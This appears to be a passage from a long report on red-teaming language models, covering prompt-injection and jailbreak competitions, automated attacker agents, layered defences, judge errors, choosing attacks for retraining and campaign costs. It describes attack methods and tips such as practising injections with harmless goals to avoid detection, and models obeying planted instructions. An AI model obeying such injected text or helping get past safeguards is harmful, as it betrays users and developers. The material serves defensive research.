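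Automated attackers such as *X-Teaming* and DialTree can now hold conversations, and on some tasks automated attackers have overtaken people. GPT-Red far outperformed human contestants at prompt injection, and Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than bounty hunters had, though it missed some of their strategies. These tests used different targets from the 2024 study, so they don't show exactly how much of the original gap has closed. The results suggest that people's remaining advantage is the variety of their ideas, since machines are now faster and succeed more often.

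Better automated attack tools help outsiders as well as developers. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain language, then chooses, runs and scores the attacks itself. It reached a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout, an open-weight model from 2025, without its human operator writing any code. Leading models are harder to break, but someone attacking a weaker one may no longer need much skill.

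### What the public competitions found

Competitions let many people attack the same models for money, which is closer to the conditions after a release than a small team's test is. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour in the contest.

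Gray Swan also measured success per session, in which a contestant could make several attempts. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts.

The late-2025 contest that OpenAI later replicated to test GPT-Red had a similar overall result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 8,648 successes, or 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

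For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. If contestants had been using up a limited supply of weaknesses, successes should have become rarer as attempts accumulated. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, contestants kept succeeding about once in every 200 attempts.

The steady success rate may reflect reused attacks rather than new weaknesses, because contestants could repeat whatever had worked and the organisers removed only exact duplicates. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The contest also gave attackers more information than they would usually have, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger.

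Newer models do much better against attacks from these contests. Gray Swan held its prompt injection arena six times between late 2025 and August 2026 and added a three-week public bounty on agents as companies deploy them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, replayed attacks from the arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But the 12 earlier defences had also looked strong on this kind of test, which replays old attacks.

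### What a stronger attacker finds

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested the models with a new attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that work in parallel and share notes. Together they make up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make an agent use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table below gives the percentage of scenarios in which each defender withstood the first 150 attempts.

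| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

These results fit the case that attackers keep the advantage if a released model stays the same while attackers improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 73% of scenarios against an attacker using the same model, but in only 34% against one using Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon withstood all three Flash attackers in every scenario, so a developer who tested it only with those would have thought it secure. With all 320 attempts, the Argon attacker broke it in 34% of scenarios.

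The table is less discouraging for developers who keep releasing stronger models. When each model attacks itself, the defender's score goes from 17% to 82%, then 73%, then 87%. Defenders have not fallen behind attackers of their own generation, at least over 150 attempts. The change from 73% to 87% compares different kinds of model, though, because Flash models belong to Google's lighter, faster line and Argon doesn't.

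Attackers also benefit from experience. In one comparison, Kurakin and colleagues started the Argon attacker with no prepared strategies. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 35% of scenarios when Argon started afresh each time, but in 5% when Argon could save what worked and reuse it in later scenarios. A developer can also apply lessons from one repair to another, but only after learning about the attacks.

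These numbers probably overstate the danger to users. The researchers switched off the defences outside the Gemini models, and the attacker's goals were mostly harmless, such as recording an unrelated health reading. A model might carry out an odd but harmless instruction and still refuse to send a password to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source even when it can't rely on its knowledge of what is dangerous. They add that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful one.

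### Why GPT-5.6 improved on one kind of attack

Nasr and colleagues exempt one kind of training from their criticism. In image recognition, adversarial training has made models robust when the attacks adapted during training, but only against the types of attack included. GPT-Red's self-play also adapts its attacks during training. If the same pattern holds for language models, GPT-5.6 should have become much harder to hijack with prompt injections, which GPT-Red practised most, and improved less against other attacks.

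According to the GPT-5.6 system card, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 70% less often than GPT-5.4 on known prompt injections delivered through search results and software functions. But on multi-turn jailbreaks, which GPT-Red had practised less, OpenAI says the model performed about as well as its recent predecessors, particularly GPT-5.5.

The simplest explanation is that training protects a model only against the kinds of attack it covers. A model can resist many prompt injections by learning not to take orders from text in a web page. That lesson helps little against a jailbreak, because the request comes from a user who is entitled to ask for things, and the model has to judge whether the answer would be harmful.

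GPT-5.6's robustness training seems to have carried over between settings for the same kind of attack, but much less from one kind of attack to another. The model also improved on prompt injections in agentic coding, which OpenAI had left out of that training. This result doesn't fit the stricter explanation that a model learns to resist only the particular attacks it has seen.

The other explanation is that the jailbreak test was too noisy to show an improvement. The test allows an adaptive attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI warns that results vary more when n is large, because the model and the grader both have to be right every time.

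Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the grader wrongly marks 0.5% of attempts as harmful. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing 100 attempts is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

The grader's mistakes would therefore lower a perfect model's score by more than a third. They could hide a small improvement, but probably not one as large as the gain on prompt injection, where the failure rate fell by about 70%. With the same grader, cutting a model's true failure rate from 1% to 0.3% per attempt would raise its score from about 22% to 45%. Chance variation on a small number of scenarios could still hide such a gain. OpenAI regards the results as a rough indication and planned to keep revising the test.

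GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, helps distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI used new techniques to train it against jailbreaks, and its refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also beat earlier models on a multi-turn test with adaptive attackers, so such tests can detect progress when it is large enough. The two multi-turn tests may not have been identical, but the results fit the first explanation better because jailbreak resistance clearly improved once OpenAI trained for it more directly.

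Astra's results also weaken the case that attackers keep the advantage. The gap that showed up in GPT-5.6 in July had narrowed by September, even against multi-turn attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. If developers can find and fill a gap in coverage within a few months, it doesn't give outsiders a permanent advantage. But the later regression in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol suggests developers may have to fill the same gap more than once.

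### Layers and detection

Defenders reply that most of these tests attack a model on its own, whereas a real attacker also faces classifiers, monitors and account bans. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But an attacker who can adapt will look for attacks that both layers miss. Nasr and colleagues still got attacks past several filters combined, though they consider them useful because filters stop less skilled attackers. UK AISI kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite its layered defenses.

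In a separate test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outer defences switched on. A publicly available attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and a version of their own attacker broke 6 within 25 attempts. The outer defences did not make the model secure, even against a short attack. The test doesn't measure how much they helped, because it used different scenarios and a much smaller budget than the main experiment.

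Some layers of defence don't have to recognise an attack. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing agents so that untrusted text can't control which actions they take. A hidden instruction might still fool the model, but it couldn't trigger a payment that the surrounding software forbids. This removes much of the attacker's benefit from moving second, because rewording the attack doesn't get around the restriction. However, it works only when the harm comes from an action, and with a jailbreak the harm is often in the answer itself.

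Defenders also argue that an attacker who needs longer is easier to catch, and Google DeepMind's results suggest this could make a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13 of 100 scenarios during the first 150 attempts and in another 21 during the next 170. A monitor that stopped the attacker after 150 attempts would have prevented 21 of the 34 failures.

In the late-2025 contest, attacks developed on other models rarely worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus transferred better, working between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attackers who want to break the most robust model will therefore probably have to practise on it, where its developer can see their attempts.

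Attackers are harder to detect when their practice looks innocent or doesn't take long. Someone preparing a prompt injection can practice on their own account with a harmless goal, then send the victim only the finished attack. The jailbreakers of 2024 usually needed less than 20 minutes, though they faced much weaker models than today's. OpenAI has described its monitoring of high-risk accounts without saying what share of attackers it catches before they succeed.

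## Choosing which attacks to retrain on

A large red-teaming run produces far more conversations than anyone can read, and most of them are failed attacks. The developer has to select the ones worth retraining on. Including harmless conversations teaches the model to refuse harmless requests, and including thousands of copies of one trick teaches it to resist that trick and little else.

A thorough filter checks each attack for validity, success, severity and repeatability. The developer then removes near-duplicates, balances the topics, sends a sample to human reviewers and sets some attacks aside for testing.

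### Validity

An attack is valid if a real adversary could have made it and it pursues the assigned goal. GPT-Red mostly checks for realism, while other systems check that the attack stays on topic. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the bank Capital One in which a classifier rejects off-topic attacks and makes the attacker try again. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the goal and the attack into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and discards the attack if the lists differ too much.

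Some invalid attacks succeed because the scoring program makes a mistake, not because the target does. Wallace and colleagues give an example in which the developer's instructions ban emojis and symbols, and the user asks for a reply in Chinese. The program counts Chinese characters as banned symbols, so it scores the attack as a success even though the target did nothing wrong. Their attackers often use ambiguous cases like this. Retraining on this attack would teach the model not to answer in Chinese.

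### Judged success

The judge's error rate matters most when real successes are rare. Suppose the same 20 million conversations were run against a model much harder to break than the 2022 chatbot, so that only 0.5% of attacks truly succeeded. Suppose also that the judge caught 95% of the successes and wrongly flagged 1% of the failures as successes.

Successes flagged: 20,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.95 = 95,000

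Failures flagged: 20,000,000 × 0.995 × 0.01 = 199,000

Share of flags that are right: 95,000 ÷ 294,000 ≈ 32%

Two-thirds of the flagged conversations are false positives, even though the judge is right about 99% of the time, because 199 attacks fail for every one that succeeds. The share of false positives grows as the model improves. If retraining cut the true success rate to 0.05%, fewer than 5% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

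One remedy is to have a second judge recheck everything the first one flagged. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it, it keeps 90,250 of the successes and only 1,990 of the failures, so about 98% of the remaining flags are correct.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

Real judges' errors aren't independent, because developers train judges on similar data and give them similar instructions, and because some replies are hard for any judge. For example, a judge that relies on tone will flag a long, fluent answer about a dangerous subject, though the answer may contain nothing usable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges accept a wrong answer when they would have given the same one, and that they tend to overrate weaker models, especially those from their own provider or family. That work measured factual accuracy,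 but a judge closely related to the target could make the same kind of error about harm, by accepting as safe a dangerous reply that it would have written itself.

Owiredu-Ashley had three models score each reply from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance), about 336 judgements in total. The judges agreed on all four jailbreaks and disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was hard or soft. One refusal scored 1, 2 and 1 because one judge gave the target credit for acknowledging the topic. These results are encouraging for clear-cut cases, but four jailbreaks are very few, and the study compared the judges with each other instead of with human labels, so a mistake shared by all three would have looked like agreement.

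Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err together. Among ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the standard formula for n judges with correlation ρ:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

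In the example, a correlation of 0.21 means that when the first judge wrongly flags a failed attack, the second judge also flags it about 22% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The table shows the effect on the whole run. The last row uses an invented correlation to illustrate stronger dependence, which Hossain and colleagues found among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies, compared with the main group.

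| Correlation between errors | Successes that both judges flag | Failures that both judges flag | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90,250 | 1,990 | 98% |
| 0.21 | about 91,200 | about 43,400 | 68% |
| 0.5 | about 92,600 | about 100,500 | 48% |

Adding judges brings little improvement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and did no better than its best member. The judges were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task with clearer answers than judging most jailbreaks.

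The most direct evidence on jailbreaks is worse than the example. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flags were right. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but the counts are clear.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%. One, the HarmBench classifier, had agreed with people 93.2% of the time in earlier tests, but on replies to direct requests in this subset it scored 45% for one target model and 58% for another.

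These replies were unusually hard to judge because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. But a second judge in a filter gets only replies selected this way, so its accuracy on ordinary replies is a poor guide to how much it will help. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, judges that normally scored 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model's replies it reads. Song and colleagues found that a GPT model's verdicts matched people's on 91.3% of the replies from GPT-4.1-mini but only 13.4% of those from a small DeepSeek model. All its errors on the DeepSeek replies were harmful replies that it missed. Llama Guard, a model built for safety checks, matched people's verdicts on 77.2% of the DeepSeek replies but wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless ones. That 60% is a rough figure, because it could be as few as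 three replies out of five. Retraining changes how a target writes, so a developer should remeasure the judge's accuracy after each round.

### Severity and repeatability

After deciding that an attack succeeded, the developer has to estimate how much harm the reply could do, as Anthropic's severity scale does for cyber jailbreaks. A model's willingness to help is separate from how useful its reply would be. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed. That rule is sensible for choosing training examples, since training is meant to remove the willingness. It's less useful for deciding what to fix first, because a wrong recipe for a poison is less urgent than a correct one.

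*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) samples several replies to each attack, because the same attack can work once and then fail. It defines an attack's success as the highest score any reply received, and calculates its strength by combining the scores of all the replies. An attack that works one time in ten has high success and low strength, but it's still a weakness because an attacker can send it repeatedly.

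As in OpenAI's multi-turn test, repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. On a standard benchmark, Zymet and colleagues allowed up to 150 attempts per goal and stopped at the first one that the judge flagged. They report success on 93.4% of goals against Llama 3 70B. Suppose a judge has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent. Even if an attacker never succeeded, the judge would credit it with

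1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

of the goals. Requiring three flagged replies would lower this to about 19%. The judge in that test may have been more accurate, so the calculation doesn't show that the result is wrong, but it shows why a single flag is weak evidence after many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal. In one of its comparisons, the attack that seemed most successful turned out to be the least successful after the researchers corrected for false flags. That attack worked by sampling a very large number of replies.

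### Near-duplicates and balance

A dataset can be large without being varied. Song and colleagues examined one with 56,000 conversations, made by applying 40 templates to 1,400 harmful goals. After they merged goals with nearly the same meaning, only 656 goals remained. For their own dataset, they compared attacks by meaning and kept the most successful attack from each group of near-copies. The result has 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 distinct goals.

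The developer has to decide when two attacks count as the same. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon competition that compared attacks by their wording, because the organisers wanted to reward teams for rephrasing a successful strategy. This approach encourages a defender to ignore surface details, but it can make many rewordings of one strategy look like separate discoveries.

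Even without copies, the easiest attacks can crowd out the rest. The competition covered both insecure code and help with cyberattacks, but most attackers later concentrated on insecure code because it was easier to obtain. Goyal and colleagues suggest scoring attackers by the harmonic mean of their success rates, which stays low if any one rate is low. An attacker with rates of 70% and 10% and one with rates of 50% and 30% both have an ordinary average of 40%, but their harmonic means are 17.5% and 37.5%.

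Judges agree more on some subjects than on others, which skews the mix of attacks further. When Song and colleagues compared two judges on one target, agreement was 91% for financial crime but 22% for unlicensed legal advice. A filter that requires both judges to agree would therefore remove most of the legal advice cases, leaving the retrained model little practice on that subject.

### Human review and the reserved test set

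People can't read all 294,000 flagged conversations, but a random sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within about three percentage points. Missed attacks are much harder to find by random sampling. In the example, the judge misses 5,000 successes among 19.7 million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 4,000 on average to find one. It makes more sense to review unflagged conversations that scored just below the judge's threshold or that a different kind of judge flagged.

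Human labels aren't fully reliable either. In the Amazon competition, three annotators with cybersecurity experience read each conversation that the automatic code check had not already settled. The organisers revised the guidelines five times. In a set of 3,900 conversations, all three annotators agreed on 72.8%, and most of those were clear wins for the defender. The majority labelled 593 attacks successful, but the vote was two to one on 369 of them (62%). Some of these may be requests that reasonable people would answer, so the developer should check them before training the model to refuse.

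The developer has to remove the test set from the pool of attacks before training starts. If the developer splits the pool at random, near-copies of the same attack will end up in both the training and test sets, and the test will mostly measure memorization. Holding out whole groups is safer, such as every attack that uses a certain disguise, or entire datasets, as Wallace and colleagues did.

### Whether to keep the top fraction

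The simplest rule is to rank the remaining attacks by score and keep the top fraction. These are the attacks an adversary would most want, and each may represent a serious weakness. But the judge can also score an attack too high by mistake, and the more attacks a developer ranks, the more of these errors will reach the top. High-scoring attacks also tend to resemble one another. Tava found that small attackers trained only for success settled on similar openings.

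The Capital One method shows the conflict between success and variety. It starts with 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics collected from the internet, which can form about 672 million pairs. In each trial, it draws 500 pairs at random. A small network estimates how likely each pair is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a score from the resulting range. The attacker model writes an attack from the pair with the highest score. Pairs with uncertain estimates sometimes score highest, so the system keeps exploring instead of always choosing the pair it rates most likely to succeed. Engineers call this kind of method a bandit, after the gambler's problem of choosing between slot machines. Once a pair has succeeded, the system can't use it again.

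Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with two settings of the bandit, one that explores more and one that concentrates on what has worked. They compared both with random pairing. These are the results against Llama 3 70B:

| | Random pairs | More exploration | More concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks judged successful | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
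| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity between attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The concentrating version found nearly three times as many successes as the exploring one, but they covered 20% fewer requests. A developer who wants to protect many subjects would get more from the exploring version's smaller set. The concentrating version's set is better for finding disguises, since it includes twice as many tactics. A single judge decided which attacks succeeded, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have counted some failures as successes and missed some real successes. The concentrating version is more vulnerable to these errors because it learns to repeat whatever the judge rewards.

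Another option is to keep attacks from the middle of the difficulty range. The case for it is strongest when the developer trains the target by reinforcement learning. In group-based methods such as GRPO, the target learns only if it resists in some attempts and fails in others. For an attack that succeeds with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both outcomes is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

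This is almost 100% for an attack that works half the time, 81% for one that works 90% of the time, and 15% for one that works 99% of the time. The strongest attacks therefore teach the target almost nothing until it has learned to resist them occasionally. The target can still learn from these attacks if the developer supplies a written safe answer, even one the target would never have produced itself.

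Song and colleagues also value borderline attacks, but as material for rewriting. Their system tests each attack on several targets with several judges. It keeps the attacks that succeed often enough and picks out weaker ones with very mixed results. Another model rewrites those, and the system keeps the rewritten attacks that pass the success threshold. The final set therefore consists of strong attacks, intended for training attackers and testing targets, so this work only indirectly supports retraining a target on attacks in the middle of the range. Mixed results can also come from judges disagreeing about one ambiguous reply, which is weak evidence of how hard the attack is to resist.

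A third option is to sample a fixed number of attacks from each combination of subject and strategy. This protects against narrow training and limits the damage from any one kind of judging error. The drawback is that rare, trivial weaknesses take up places that could have gone to more attacks on a dangerous subject. A developer can reduce this problem by setting a minimum severity first.

The Amazon competition suggests that even failed attacks can be useful. Five university teams built attackers and five built defenders, and four tournaments produced 19,683 usable conversations. To test the data, Goyal and colleagues retrained Mistral 7B, a small open model, only on conversations where the defender behaved well. After the model trained on 9,942 conversations without vulnerable code, the share of its code that was secure rose from 72.6% to 86.0%. In a separate run with 13,336 conversations,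 its refusal rate on requests for help with cyberattacks rose from 57.1% to 73.9%.

This approach saves work because the defender has already written a good answer. It worked here partly because the answers came from systems that the teams had spent months hardening. Training a model on its own successful defences would mostly reinforce what it can already do. The experiment had no comparison group trained on successful attacks with corrected answers, so it can't show which kind of conversation is better to train on.

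### Why OpenAI trained on the weaker half

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and reserved the stronger half for testing. Wallace and colleagues ranked the attacks by running each one several times against a defender model and averaging the results.

Reserving the stronger half of the attacks for testing means the model can't pass by handling only attacks as strong as those it trained on. It also makes the test closer to the situation after release, when outsiders keep improving their attacks. A random split would probably have produced a higher but less informative score.

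Wallace and colleagues don't give a separate reason for training on the weaker half, which may just be what was left. Using weaker attacks may help because a target that sometimes resists an attack gets a useful signal from reinforcement learning. However, the model never trains on the most effective attacks in the set. A developer could add those to the next model's training, but would then need new attacks for testing.

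The split has two other limits. Both halves come from the same attacker and the same kinds of task, so the test shows whether resistance extends to stronger attacks but not whether it extends to unfamiliar ones. The completely held-out datasets are better for that. The ranking also depends partly on luck. Suppose every attack in a set truly works half the time, and the developer tries each one four times. About 31% of the attacks will succeed three or four times, with an average success rate of 80%. If the developer tests those attacks again, their average will drop to about 50% without any retraining. For a fair comparison, the developer therefore has to run the selected attacks again on both the old model and the new one.

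### What the target learns from each attack

A developer can teach the target with a written answer or with a reward. *X-Teaming* uses written answers in its public training set, XGuard-Train. The set has 30,000 conversations, averaging about five turns, which the researchers built from 10,000 harmful goals in 13 risk categories. Wherever an attack had succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a written refusal, so the target learns to refuse at that point in the conversation. *MART* instead used the target's own best answers.

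To train with a reward, the developer gives the target only the attack, lets it reply, and reinforces the replies that resist. The developer doesn't need an example answer for every attack, and the target can find responses that suit the task, such as ignoring a planted instruction and continuing the task. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 this way. The method depends heavily on the judge, because it chooses the attacks before training and scores every new reply during training.

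False flags cause different problems in the two methods. With written answers, a false flag replaces a harmless reply with a refusal. This changes little if the original reply was already a refusal, but if it was a safe and useful answer, such as how to store medicines out of a child's reach, the training teaches the target to withhold it. In the example, 199,000 of the 294,000 flagged conversations are false flags, so if even a small proportion contained useful answers, they would add thousands of training examples that teach over-refusal. With a reward, the judge penalises the useful answer directly, and can do so every time the target produces it.

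Correct labels can also cause over-refusal if every training conversation about a subject ends in a refusal, so developers mix in harmless conversations. The most useful ones share an attack's subject and style but not its purpose, such as a student's question about why two cleaning products are dangerous together. The closer the match, the less the target model can rely on surface features to tell harmless requests from attacks.

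Small changes in over-refusal affect many people. If a model has 10 million harmless conversations a day, an increase of half a percentage point means 50,000 more refusals a day. The Amazon competition discouraged teams from accepting that cost by multiplying each defender's success rate by the fourth power of its usefulness, measured as a fraction of the original model's. The usefulness tests included harmless conversations about security. A team that stopped 95% of attacks but kept only 90% of its usefulness would score

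95 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 62

A team that stopped 80% of attacks and lost no usefulness would score 80. The fourth power reflects a judgement about how much to value usefulness, and a developer protecting against biological weapons might reasonably choose a gentler penalty for lost usefulness than one running a homework helper.

### Checks before release

A retrained model should have to pass the old attacks, the reserved ones, new ones from an attacker that can adapt, harmless look-alikes, and tests of ordinary ability. The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to excuse a failure on one test because another went well.

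The results for XGuard-Train show why one overall score isn't enough. *X-Teaming* trained three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model: one on general data alone, one on general data plus an older safety set, SafeMTData, and one on general data plus 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. ActorAttack, in the second row, is the rival attack method that produced SafeMTData.

| Test | General data only | With SafeMTData | With XGuard-Train |
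|---|---|---|---|
| *X-Teaming* attacks that succeed | 79.2% | 77.4% | 40.9% |
| ActorAttack attacks that succeed | 21.4% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Plain harmful requests that succeed | 10.0% | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| Errors on XSTest, a test for exaggerated refusals | 34.9% | 36.2% | 27.8% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 70% | 33% | 63% |

Each safety set worked best against the method that had generated it. A developer who tested the version trained on SafeMTData only against ActorAttack would have seen failures fall by more than half, but would have missed that it barely improved against *X-Teaming* and lost more than half its score in mathematics. XGuard-Train did better overall, and the Qwen model trained on it made fewer errors about when to refuse. But that model also answered slightly more of the plain harmful requests and lost seven points in mathematics, so it might still fail a strict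 release test.

The same training affected a small Llama model differently. Its mathematics score didn't change, but its errors on XSTest rose from 24.0% to 28.0%. The researchers say that *X-Teaming*'s success rate against it fell from 80.5% to 22.6%, but their table gives 52.2% after training. The difference is probably because the table's figure comes from a larger attack, with 50 plans per goal and up to ten turns. If so, the larger attack undid about half of the improvement, and developers reporting a release test should state how large an attack they used.

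### An experiment to settle the choice

None of these studies compares the selection rules directly. To do so, a developer could collect one pool of successful attacks and have people check them all, so that judging errors don't favour one rule. It would then draw four training sets of equal size from the pool: the highest-scoring attacks, attacks of medium difficulty, a diverse sample and a random sample. It would train a copy of the same model on each set, adding the same general data and harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and repeat each run several times to measure the effect of chance. Attacks of medium difficulty should help most in reinforcement learning, so the developer would need to run the comparison once with reinforcement learning and once with training on written answers.

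The main test would use attackers that had no part in building the pool, including people and another company's model. Each attacker would have the same budget to adapt to each version of the model, and reviewers would label the results without knowing which version they were reading. The test would need about 900 goals per version to detect a drop in attack success from 20% to 15% with reasonable confidence. The developer would also have to adjust the versions to the same rate of over-refusal before comparing them, because otherwise the one that refused most would probably score best.

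Repeating the comparison with sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 attacks would show whether the result depends on scale. The top fraction may work well in a small set, where each example matters more, but fall behind in larger sets as more of the added examples are near-copies. If the diverse sample stopped outside attackers best at every size, a developer would have good reason to spend less on generating conversations and more on sorting them.

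## What an attack costs each side

The hypothetical run of 20 million conversations lets us estimate the price of a large campaign. The attacker and target together generate about 110 billion tokens, but their input is far larger, because a language model has to process the whole conversation again before adding each message.

By the tenth exchange, the attacker is rereading nine earlier exchanges of 550 tokens each, and the target is rereading those plus the attacker's latest message. Over one conversation, the reading comes to

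Attacker: 550 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) = 24,750 tokens

Target: 24,750 + (10 × 150) = 26,250 tokens

In a ten-exchange conversation, the models read 51,000 tokens and write 5,500. Over the whole run, they read about 1 trillion tokens. Reading grows roughly with the square of a conversation's length, so with 20 exchanges the models would write twice as much but read about four times as much.

### Pricing the run

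In September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for its small model, GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra cost 100 times as much for both. The provider caches text the model has already processed, charging 25% extra to store it and a tenth of the usual price each time the model rereads it. In this run, about 819 billion of the tokens read would come from the cache and 201 billion would be new.

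| Cost of the run | Luna as attacker and target | Astra as attacker and target |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $55,000 | $5.5 million |
| Reading without caching | $102,000 | $10.2 million |
| Reading with caching | $33,000 | $3.3 million |
| Total without caching | $157,000 | $15.7 million |
| Total with caching | $88,000 | $8.8 million |

The models read nine times as many tokens as they write, and reading makes up about two-thirds of the bill without caching. Caching reduces the total cost of reading to less than that of writing.

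A developer could also use Luna to attack Astra, which would cost about $5.7 million with caching. Only $31,000 of that would go on the attacker, so a cheaper attacker saves little more when the target is expensive. It may also find fewer successful attacks, since attackers built on stronger models broke more defenders in Google DeepMind's tests.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a further 50% discount for batch jobs, which customers can combine with caching. Batch jobs don't return answers immediately, but red-teaming usually doesn't need them to. However, each message in a conversation depends on the one before it, so a ten-exchange conversation needs 20 batches in a row. Cached text expires after five minutes or an hour, so a slow batch could lose the caching discount.

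The totals leave out the attacker's instructions and any hidden reasoning, which providers bill as written text. Having each model reason for 1,000 tokens before every message would add $200,000 to Luna's bill or $20 million to Astra's, more than everything else in the run. But a developer running its own models pays less than list price, which includes the provider's profit.

### Judges and reviewers

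Judging costs much less. If a judge reads each finished conversation along with 1,000 tokens of instructions and writes a 100-token verdict, judging all 20 million conversations would cost $14,000 with Luna or $1.4 million with Astra. It would be cheaper to have Luna judge every conversation and Astra review only those Luna flags than to use Astra for all of them. With 294,000 flags, as in the earlier example, Astra's part would cost about $21,000.

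Human review is the expensive part. If an expert earns $100 an hour and needs ten minutes per conversation, checking a sample of 1,000 costs about $17,000. Checking all 294,000 flagged conversations would cost $4.9 million, more than 50 times as much as generating the whole run with Luna.

A real case from 2026 shows the same imbalance on a smaller scale. Dheekonda and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, gave their agent 68 goals for attacking Llama Scout. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials, and its judge recorded 401 full jailbreaks, or one for every 19 trials. The paper gives no dollar cost, but even if each trial involved 10,000 written tokens, the writing would cost about $39 at Luna's prices, or 10 cents per jailbreak. A person would need about 67 hours to check the jailbreaks at ten minutes each.

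The paper's headline success rate of 85% also needs checking. It matches the share of attacks that produced a "finding", 573 out of 674, but only 421 attacks, or 62%, got the model to help fully or partially. The other 152 findings, the same number as were rated low-severity, appear to come from attacks that the same results count as refusals.

Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* argues that the scarce skill is now deciding which of several hundred findings pose a real risk. It also points out that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so 10 cents per jailbreak is a poor guide to the cost of breaking a current leading model. The three hours covered only a few kinds of attack, and Dheekonda and colleagues say fuller assessments take days.

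### What OpenAI's search cost

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median price of $1.94 an hour for renting an A100 in November 2026. At that price, the 700,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI used to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost about $1.36 million. Providers' prices ranged from $0.58 to $5.07 an hour in June 2026, according to *Cheapest A100 rental per hour* (gpu-cost.pages.dev, 2026), so the same search would cost between $0.4 million and $3.5 million depending on the provider.

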